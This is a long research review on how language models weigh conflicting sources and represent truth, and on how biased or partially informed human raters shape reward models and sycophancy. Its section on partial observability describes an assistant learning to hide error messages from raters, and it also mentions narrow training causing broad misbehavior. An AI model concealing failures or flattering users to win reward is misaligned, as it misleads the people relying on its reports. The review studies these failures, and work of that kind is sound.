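In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two employers, and each set appeared in five texts of one style. When newspaper-style texts contradicted novel-style texts, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability 64% of the time. It favored newspapers over social media 61% of the time, and correct spelling over bad spelling 60% of the time. Each side had only one version of each fact, so the result can't be explained by one side's probability being split among several versions. The preference for newspapers was just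 as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the style of the test can't explain it either.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features predict that a text agrees with the rest of the data. To test this, they put the names of invented newspapers at the start of biographies. Biographies from one group of newspapers mostly agreed with other texts about the same people, and those from another group mostly didn't. When the training data had just one biography of a person from each group, the model favored the first group's version. The experimenters also reversed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels by making the novel-style version agree with nine out of ten supporting texts.

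This means a model could believe one careful source over several careless ones about a person few texts mention, because the careful source agreed with the majority elsewhere. But the model would still be judging sources by agreement rather than truth. The Chinese state's scripted news articles are formal, presumably well spelled and consistent with one another, so a preference of this kind would probably make a model more likely to believe them. Li and colleagues trained an existing model on synthetic biographies and caution that the findings may not apply to real data.

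### Inferring what kind of author is writing

On a more ambitious account, models infer what kind of author wrote a text and continue it as that kind of author would. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call a group of authors with common features a *persona*. No author is right about everything, but if truthful authors resemble one another, in style or in the facts they agree on, a model could learn to imitate them in general, even on subjects where it has seen few of them.

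Their main evidence comes from further training Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to some of the questions in *TruthfulQA*. On unrelated questions from the same set, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% as rated by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by the researchers. Training on false answers cut the share to 10% and 7% on the same two measures. Training on ordinary quiz questions, as a control, didn't improve truthfulness. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the training probably changed which answers the model gave rather than what information it had stored.

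A simpler explanation for part of this is that the model could have learned to say "no" more often, which is often the right answer in *TruthfulQA* because many of its questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that a narrow set of falsehoods can make a model less truthful elsewhere than it gives that a narrow set of truths can make it more truthful.

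Later work has also found that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model on insecure computer code can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. One would expect this if training shifts a model into a general mode instead of teaching it only the task, though the finding concerns bad behavior more than false beliefs.

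Joshi and colleagues also tested the persona account in a small model where they controlled all the data. Named agents wrote equations with four invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some agents were truthful about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. The model was then tested on new agents whose equations had covered only three of the operators. It correctly predicted that a truthful new agent would be truthful about the fourth. In the other corpus, each agent was right about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful agents. After training on this corpus, the model predicted that the most truthful new agent would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

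The researchers then examined the model's internal activations with *probes*, simple classifiers that try to extract a particular piece of information from them. Just before the model wrote an answer, a probe could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was speaking. A probe could recover the result of an unrelated calculation less than 50% of the time. So the model seems to work out both answers and then pick the one that suits the agent. That may be why a little extra training can change how truthful a model is, since the training only has to change which answer the model picks.

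This experiment is more favorable to the account than real text is, because every equation began with its agent's name. Ordinary web pages don't have such a reliable label, and truthful authors disagree with one another more than these agents did.

### Do models represent truth?

If models separate reliable authors from unreliable ones, they may also have a general internal signal for whether a statement is true. Many researchers have found that a simple probe of a model's activations can tell true statements from false ones, often across different subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a signal could arise without anyone labeling statements as true or false.

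Their idea is that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Suppose that each text contains two statements, and that both are correct with probability $\rho$ and both random otherwise. A model that notices that the first statement is false should stop expecting the correct answer in the second. With many possible answers, tracking this one fact lowers the loss on the second answer by

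$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 nats if half of the texts are true, but only 0.056 if 99% are. Even so, a small model trained on the 99% corpus learned to separate true from false. It memorized the correct answers within 1,000 batches, and the separation appeared rather suddenly after about 7,500. The separation didn't appear when the corpus contained no false texts.

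In this experiment, however, "true" means the most frequent answer to that question in the training data. A model whose training data mostly gave Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania would presumably put "Philadelphia" on the true side. The signal would still help catch rare errors, but not common misconceptions.

It is also unclear how much falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, though only in 0.09% of cases. This is weak evidence that falsehoods cluster, because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation would normally be marked false even though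 the report is true.

Their test on Llama 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, is more convincing. In sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences on the same subject than after true ones. The researchers then shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the probability of the correct answer tended to rise again, even after the false sentences. So the model uses its truth signal, but detecting a falsehood can make it more likely to write another one, because more falsehoods are then the likely continuation of the text.

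Recent tests suggest that the signal is fairly robust. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single truth direction to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The direction ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 94% to 100% of the time. It was less effective at classifying individual statements. When the researchers set it to mislabel only 1% of the false statements as true, it correctly labeled just half of the true ones in the median model.

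It is harder to tell whether such probes detect truth or something that usually accompanies it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may track how likely or coherent a statement is, but it also offers some evidence against the simplest version of that worry. It compares false statements that people of a past era believed with ones they rejected, and finds that the direction separating the two groups is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. A model can thus distinguish "people once believed this" from "this is true". But modern writers often say explicitly that a historical belief was wrong, so the test is less reassuring about misconceptions that most writers still share.

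### Learning from noisy labels, in networks and people

Labels can be wrong, just as text can, and a network with enough capacity can fit every wrong label it sees. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap* (Schonfeld and Wisnia, 2026) compares this with how people learn from unreliable rewards. The *feedback–truth gap* is how much more closely a learner follows its feedback than the truth.

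A network's gap is its accuracy on the training labels minus its accuracy on held-out data. When 40% of the labels were randomly changed, ordinary networks gradually memorized the wrong labels, and the gap kept growing. With clean labels, the gap disappeared. The memorized errors are random, so a network can't apply them to new cases, but networks with a larger gap were less accurate on new cases. Limiting how much a network could memorize reduced the gap, although the settings that reduced it most didn't give the best accuracy.

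The human data came from 292 people aged 8 to 30, who repeatedly chose between two options. One option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and these odds occasionally swapped. After a swap, people's choices matched the feedback more closely than they matched the option that was now better. This gap peaked within about five trials and closed over 15 to 20 trials, and 99.3% of people returned to choosing the better option steadily.

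Schonfeld and Wisnia conclude that people close the gap through "active behavioral regulation", which the networks lack. They point out that people with larger gaps recovered faster. But they infer this regulation from the recovery and did not observe it directly, and their own mathematical model doesn't need it. In that model, a learner has a fast estimate that follows feedback and a slow one that follows the truth. After a change of size $\Delta$, the gap at time $t$ is

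$$\text{gap}(t) = \Delta\left(e^{-\alpha_{\text{slow}}t} - e^{-\alpha_{\text{fast}}t}\right)$$

where the two $\alpha$s are the speeds of the estimates. If the fast estimate is four times as fast, the gap rises to about 47% of the change. It then shrinks to zero by itself, because both terms do.

A simpler explanation is that people kept getting new evidence. Every trial brought a new reward, and on average the better option earned more. The networks saw the same wrong labels repeatedly, with nothing to correct them. To show that people have a special ability to recover, researchers would have to give networks fresh labels too, or give people the same misleading feedback repeatedly.

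The claim that all 292 people showed the gap is also weaker than it sounds. The measure adds up only the stretches where the gap is positive, so it can't be negative, and random fluctuations would make it positive for almost anyone. A third experiment recorded the brain activity of 25 people and also found a gap. But it used each participant's own expectation as the "truth", and the researchers could read that expectation from the recordings only slightly better than chance.

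### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

Language models are normally trained to reproduce text. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would try to explain what it observes instead of imitating people. If a web page names Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, the system would treat it as true that someone wrote this, and separately estimate the probability that Philadelphia is the capital. One possible explanation for the page is that its author thought of a famous city and guessed.

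The 2025 proposal plans research more than it reports results, but some of the experiments above are relevant to parts of it. Joshi and colleagues' small model used the names of agents to predict who would be truthful about an operator. Li and colleagues' model learned to tell groups of newspapers apart when the newspaper's name came before the biography but not when it came at the end, presumably because a model that reads from left to right has already processed the claim by then. So source labels can help, but their position matters.

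However, knowing who said something doesn't establish who is right. Suppose two thirds of writers name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania and one third name Harrisburg. Philadelphia could be the capital, with writers right two thirds of the time, or Harrisburg could be, with writers right one third of the time. As with the coin and the reporter, both explanations predict the same text, so more text can't show which is correct. To learn how reliable its sources are, the system needs some statements it can verify independently, for example using official records, measurements or proofs.

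Even a source with a good record on such statements can mislead a system. If a system learned to trust the majority on state capitals because the majority was right about ones like Columbia, South Carolina, it would become more confident in the majority's wrong answer for Pennsylvania (Philadelphia instead of Harrisburg), unless it also learned that people often guess a famous city.

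## Which mistakes do human raters share?

Trusting the majority is also risky when the majority consists of raters whose choices train a reward model. Averaging raters usually helps, and the classic argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the French philosopher who published it in 1785. Suppose that $n$ raters, an odd number, judge independently and that each is right with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

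$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 raters is right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98%. But on a question where each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because many people share a misconception, a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

The amount of agreement between raters doesn't show whether they tend to get a question right or wrong. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time give the same verdict 82% of the time, and so do two raters who are each wrong 90% of the time. Counting votes can't distinguish these cases, but asking raters to predict each other's answers can help. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about professional work, where raters might agree because they all respond to surface features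 that have little to do with quality.

Their own experiment shows how well averaging can work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, and practicing attorneys compared the documents in pairs. The attorneys preferred the version meant to be better in only about 67% of comparisons, but rankings that combined the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. However, the prompts set that order, so the attorneys could also have been responding to anything else the prompts changed, such as length.

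### What raters overlook

Raters notice a refusal or a clumsy sentence immediately, but checking a fact takes knowledge and time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. Different crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

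The second group may have cared little about factual errors, or it may have missed errors that the first group found because the first group had been told to look for them. A reward model trained on the quality scores would learn the same thing either way.

Even people who are looking for factual errors can be swayed by their overall impression. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but they should have been no less factual than the others. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, probably because they had already decided the responses were bad.

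### Confidence, length and polish

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and didn't show crowdworkers these instructions. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but crowdworkers found more.

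So the crowd's mistake depended on a feature of the answer, which makes it a systematic error that a reward model can learn. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although good answers might sound more confident. Complicated language had a less consistent effect. It made answers seem less repetitive than they were, but didn't significantly change how many factual errors the crowd reported. The models date from 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

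Raters also tend to prefer longer answers, though the strength of this preference varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that act as judges, human annotators favored the longer response most often in Hindi, where they picked it 85.6% of the time when judging relevance.

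Raters are sometimes right to prefer a longer answer, because it may contain more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on two methods that make a reward model less sensitive to length. Both methods made the model worse at predicting raters' choices overall, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had favored the longer answer. But the paper also cites evidence that controlling for length substantially reorders the rankings of models in crowdsourced comparisons.

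Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's choices between two responses with preference models' predictions of those choices. In one example, most human evaluators chose an answer with specific technical details, but the models predicted they would choose a vague list of broad topics.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's false belief, stated or implied. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favored truthful responses, other things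 being equal.

This finding leaves open whether raters like agreement too much, because a user is often right. A response that agrees with someone who says Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania ought to win. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They examined HH-RLHF, votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. A language model graded the users' claims and how strongly each response agreed with them. For each data set they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable:

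| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three data sets. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters enjoy agreement. That explanation fits the Chatbot Arena data better, since voters there strongly favored responses that endorsed invalid moral claims.

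Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters' roles explain some of the difference. Voters on Chatbot Arena may choose the answer they like, while annotators for Community Alignment work in a project about differing values. The gaps also include the effects of traits that often accompany agreement, such as warmth or length. These effects matter most for Chatbot Arena, where the two responses usually come from different models.

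Even if users in the training data are mostly right, raters who reward agreement with valid claims might teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. The model might then reward agreement when the user is wrong, and users may not notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher quality, trusted sycophantic models more, and thought them less biased.

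### Seeing only part of the work

Careful raters can also be misled when they see only part of what a model did. For example, an assistant might run dozens of commands on a computer while the rater sees only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. The rater has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what could have produced that log, and judges the work by its expected value:

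$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

If raters choose between logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these expected values as scores, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant) instead of $G$.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth +6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6 because the user discovers it later, and not trying 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant didn't try or that it hid a failure. If the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of only 10%, an empty log has an expected value of −0.6. The three possible behaviors then compare as follows:

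| Assistant's behavior | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | +1 | +1 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | +2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors gets the highest score, although it is worse for the user than leaving them visible. This changes only if the rater thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that an empty log conceals a failure. Adding raters wouldn't help, because they would all see the same log and most would probably interpret it the same way.

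Lang and colleagues prove something more general. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of a way of behaving, $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value to the raters. The difference between them is the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

Suppose no behavior both looks best to raters and is truly best. The behavior that looks best then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best behavior, so the left side is larger for it. It must therefore make raters overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

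The researchers call the first effect *deceptive inflation*, which includes hiding errors and doesn't require intent to deceive. They call the other *overjustification*, which means giving up real value to avoid looking bad. For example, if a program installs silently and a suspicious rater assumes nothing happened, an assistant might learn to print long logs that the user would rather not read.

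Knowing what raters believe would help. In small simulations, a learner that knew a simulated rater's exact beliefs found the best behavior in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed. Real developers don't have this knowledge, and even perfect knowledge isn't always enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off, so developers can't learn from comparisons how much the user minds losing them.

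### Conditions that affect many raters at once

Raters who work for the same contractor may have the same schedule, instructions and exposure to distressing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress could shift raters' judgments in a consistent direction, for example toward answers that immediately validate the user's feelings.

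Suppose 20% of comparisons come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If raters were otherwise evenly split, the reward model would score the validating answer about 0.12 higher. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, and training can amplify a small but consistent lead.

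Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, which is a separate problem. If $N$ raters work in teams of $n$ and the correlation within a team is $\rho$, their average is only as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. For 1,000 raters in teams of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, this is about 48. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 1,000 independent raters would almost never be wrong, but a majority of these 1,000 would be wrong roughly 8% of the time.

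Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tested their hypothesis on any raters, and their numbers are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare models' answers. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and the researchers don't know how many of those workers also compare answers.

They plan a pilot study of three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to test whether they can measure emotional style reliably. The pilot can't show that stressed raters caused that style. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing this would require companies' private records of individual raters. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it has affected a real model.

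### When experts disagree

Hiring experts may not avoid these problems, because experts often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental-health prompts. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

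The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. By a common convention, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 |
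| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder. The agreement coefficients were low even though a rating typically fell only about half a point from the group's average. This may be partly because the responses didn't differ much in quality, so even small disagreements made up most of the variation in scores.

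The disagreement about boundaries was larger and followed a pattern. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 96% of those that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. According to interviews, the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

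Both psychiatrists could be completely accurate by their own standards. They disagreed about what a good response should do, so no single score is right until someone chooses a standard. If one gives a 4 and the other a 2, a model trained on the average learns from a 3, which neither psychiatrist would have given.

But Jafari and colleagues go too far when they treat the disagreement in general as principled rather than as error. Whether a response is likely to cause harm is at least partly a question of fact, even if nobody can check the answer, and when experts disagree on such a question, someone must be wrong. One of the psychiatrists said their profession predicts suicide risk with only 54% accuracy. If that figure is right, the majority of three psychiatrists judging independently would be correct just 56% of the time.

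The evidence that a consistent philosophy guided each psychiatrist's scores also has weaknesses. The article first states that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. On the second reading, the strictest psychiatrist also saw the most danger. If 5 meant best, the same psychiatrist saw the least, which doesn't fit a uniformly strict outlook. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't measure how much of the variation was random. The researchers rightly call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other experts.

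### Six reasons for an unreliable label

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues tried to separate errors from differences of opinion in the Anthropic data set by comparing its labels with those of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight models agreed with 37% of the labels, only one to three agreed with 19%, and none agreed with 7%. The researchers considered these last two groups, more than a quarter of the labels, doubtful.

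Three annotators then examined 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and explained their choices. Unlike the original raters, they could answer that both responses were good or that both were bad. The researchers looked for causes in three groups of doubtful comparisons, and found six:

| Cause | All eight models rejected the label | Annotators called both responses bad | Annotators disagreed with one another |
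|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some of the mislabeling is obvious. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, one response recommended a bed and toys, and the other suggested asking the dog. The original rater preferred the second. Careless choices like this are probably close to random, so they would matter less in a large data set. Raters can also disagree without anyone making an error, because the question is subjective or because they use different criteria or thresholds. When both responses contain misinformation, raters who have to choose one end up scoring one falsehood above another.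 The researchers recommend letting raters reject both.

The eight models' verdicts were also used to clean the data automatically, by reversing some labels and removing others. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. But GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the result reflects its ratings and doesn't show that the new answers were more often true.

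The main weakness of the analysis is that the eight reward models used as the standard had themselves learned from preference data, so they could share some of the raters' biases. If raters preferred a confident false answer to a cautious true one, and all eight models also scored the false answer higher, Yeh and colleagues would put that label among the most reliable 37%. Their method can find careless labels, but it is likely to miss mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

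## What happens when a model is trained to please biased raters?

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred "Philadelphia" to "Harrisburg", so the reward model scored "Philadelphia" about 0.41 points higher. A model trained on those scores could end up answering "Philadelphia" much more or less often than 60% of the time, even nearly always or hardly ever. The result depends on how often it gave that answer before this training and how hard the training pushes it toward high scores.

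### How training changes the odds

Shapira and colleagues start from a standard description of this kind of training. The *base policy*, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the model's distribution over answers before training against the reward. Training looks for a new distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

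The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number $\beta$ is the *optimization pressure*: the larger it is, the less the penalty matters. The best possible policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we compare two answers, $Z$ cancels:

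$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)} \times e^{\beta\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the base policy in place of the prior odds and the lead in reward in place of the likelihood ratio. With Bradley–Terry scores, a lead of 0.41 points corresponds to raters who prefer Philadelphia by 1.5 to one. Training multiplies the model's odds of answering "Philadelphia" by 1.5 at $\beta = 1$ and by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, at $\beta = 10$. A model that started out evenly split would give that answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 10$. Training at $\beta = 10$ is roughly equivalent to mistakenly counting the same evidence ten times.

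Now suppose that a user states a false belief, and that answers agreeing with it earn one point more than answers correcting it. The share of agreeing answers after training depends on their share before:

| Agreeing answers in the base policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the problem. This is roughly true under weak pressure, but the last column shows that confidence only delays the problem if the pressure keeps increasing.

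Their general result covers any behavior, not just agreement. If $g$ measures how strongly an answer shows the behavior, training changes its average by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers. So training makes a behavior more common exactly when the base policy's high-scoring answers tend to show it. When an answer either agrees or doesn't, and a share $p$ of base answers agree, the change is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$. Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. For the first entry in the table this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1)/1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

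### Typical answers and exceptional ones

Under weak pressure, only average rewards matter. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower. Under strong pressure a few exceptional answers can decide the result, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows so fast with $r$. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of the change can even reverse as $\beta$ increases. In this illustration (the rewards are invented), 30% of the base answers always agree with the user's error:

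| Rewards | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers score 1 and correcting answers 0 | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| The same, but one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5 | 39% | 32% | 1% |
| Correcting answers score 1 and agreeing answers 0, but one agreeing answer in a hundred scores 5 | 22% | 28% | 93% |

The most worrying case is the last row, where the reward strongly favors correction on average and a lightly trained model agrees with the user less than it did before. But one kind of agreeing answer, perhaps an unusually persuasive defense of the user's mistake, scores far above everything else. It makes up 0.3% of the base answers and 92% of the answers at $\beta = 2$. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would think that training reduces sycophancy.

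### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A rater's choice between two corrections gives no evidence about whether raters prefer corrections to agreement. Only a *mixed pair*, one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can create a gap between the average rewards of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias on a prompt as the average, over mixed pairs, of the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this measure is positive.

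Agreement can get a lower average reward than correction even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.09), so it gets the lower average reward. Even in this example, training soon drops the very bad answers, and sycophancy rises at any $\beta$ above roughly 0.1.

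Real choices don't fit the formula exactly, so the fitted scores can favor the opposite of what raters favor on average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which raters' average log odds favor agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favor correction by 0.07. They also prove that this can't happen if the bias is large enough compared with the misfit.

The raters' bias is toward whatever the user believes, not toward one side of a dispute. Balancing the data between supporters and opponents of a policy, for example, wouldn't remove it, because raters could favor answers that agree with the user in both groups. The reward model would then learn to score agreement highly.

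### What the scores favored in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took questions from *TruthfulQA* and other question sets and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise, but adds "I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, each trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

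Truthful answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar across question sets and across reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

The instructions to support the user may have made answers more encouraging or less hedged, as well as more likely to agree, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Since raters tend to reward confidence, these differences may explain part of the gap. Commercial developers also often use larger reward models, which might do better or worse.

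The researchers then tested whether this gap predicts what happens under optimization pressure. They used *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This changes behavior without any training. If 30% of answers agree and every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, the selected answer agrees unless all $N$ are corrections. The probability that it agrees is therefore $1 - 0.7^N$. With four answers this is 76%, the same as training at $\beta = 2$ in the first table. How much higher the agreeing answers score makes no difference, because selection depends only on which answer ranks first.

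As $N$ grew, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher than correction, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. The same reward model measured this gap in scores and picked Llama 3's answers, so the gap was almost guaranteed to have some success in predicting the direction of the change. But the gap came from answers that a different model had written on instruction, and it still predicted the direction for answers that Llama 3 wrote freely. A version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but that comparison involves only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the raters' bias as the cause.

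### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, the one closest to the ordinary result of training comes from the penalty

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

When agreeing answers always score one point more, $\lambda$ is 1, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30% instead of rising to 54% or 76%. In the example with a rare, very high-scoring agreeing answer, $\lambda$ is zero at $\beta = 1$ and 1.7 at $\beta = 2$, so a penalty chosen for one level of pressure can fail at another. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts with a false belief.

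They haven't trained a model with this correction and checked whether it keeps the other benefits of human feedback, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained with the correction may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing.

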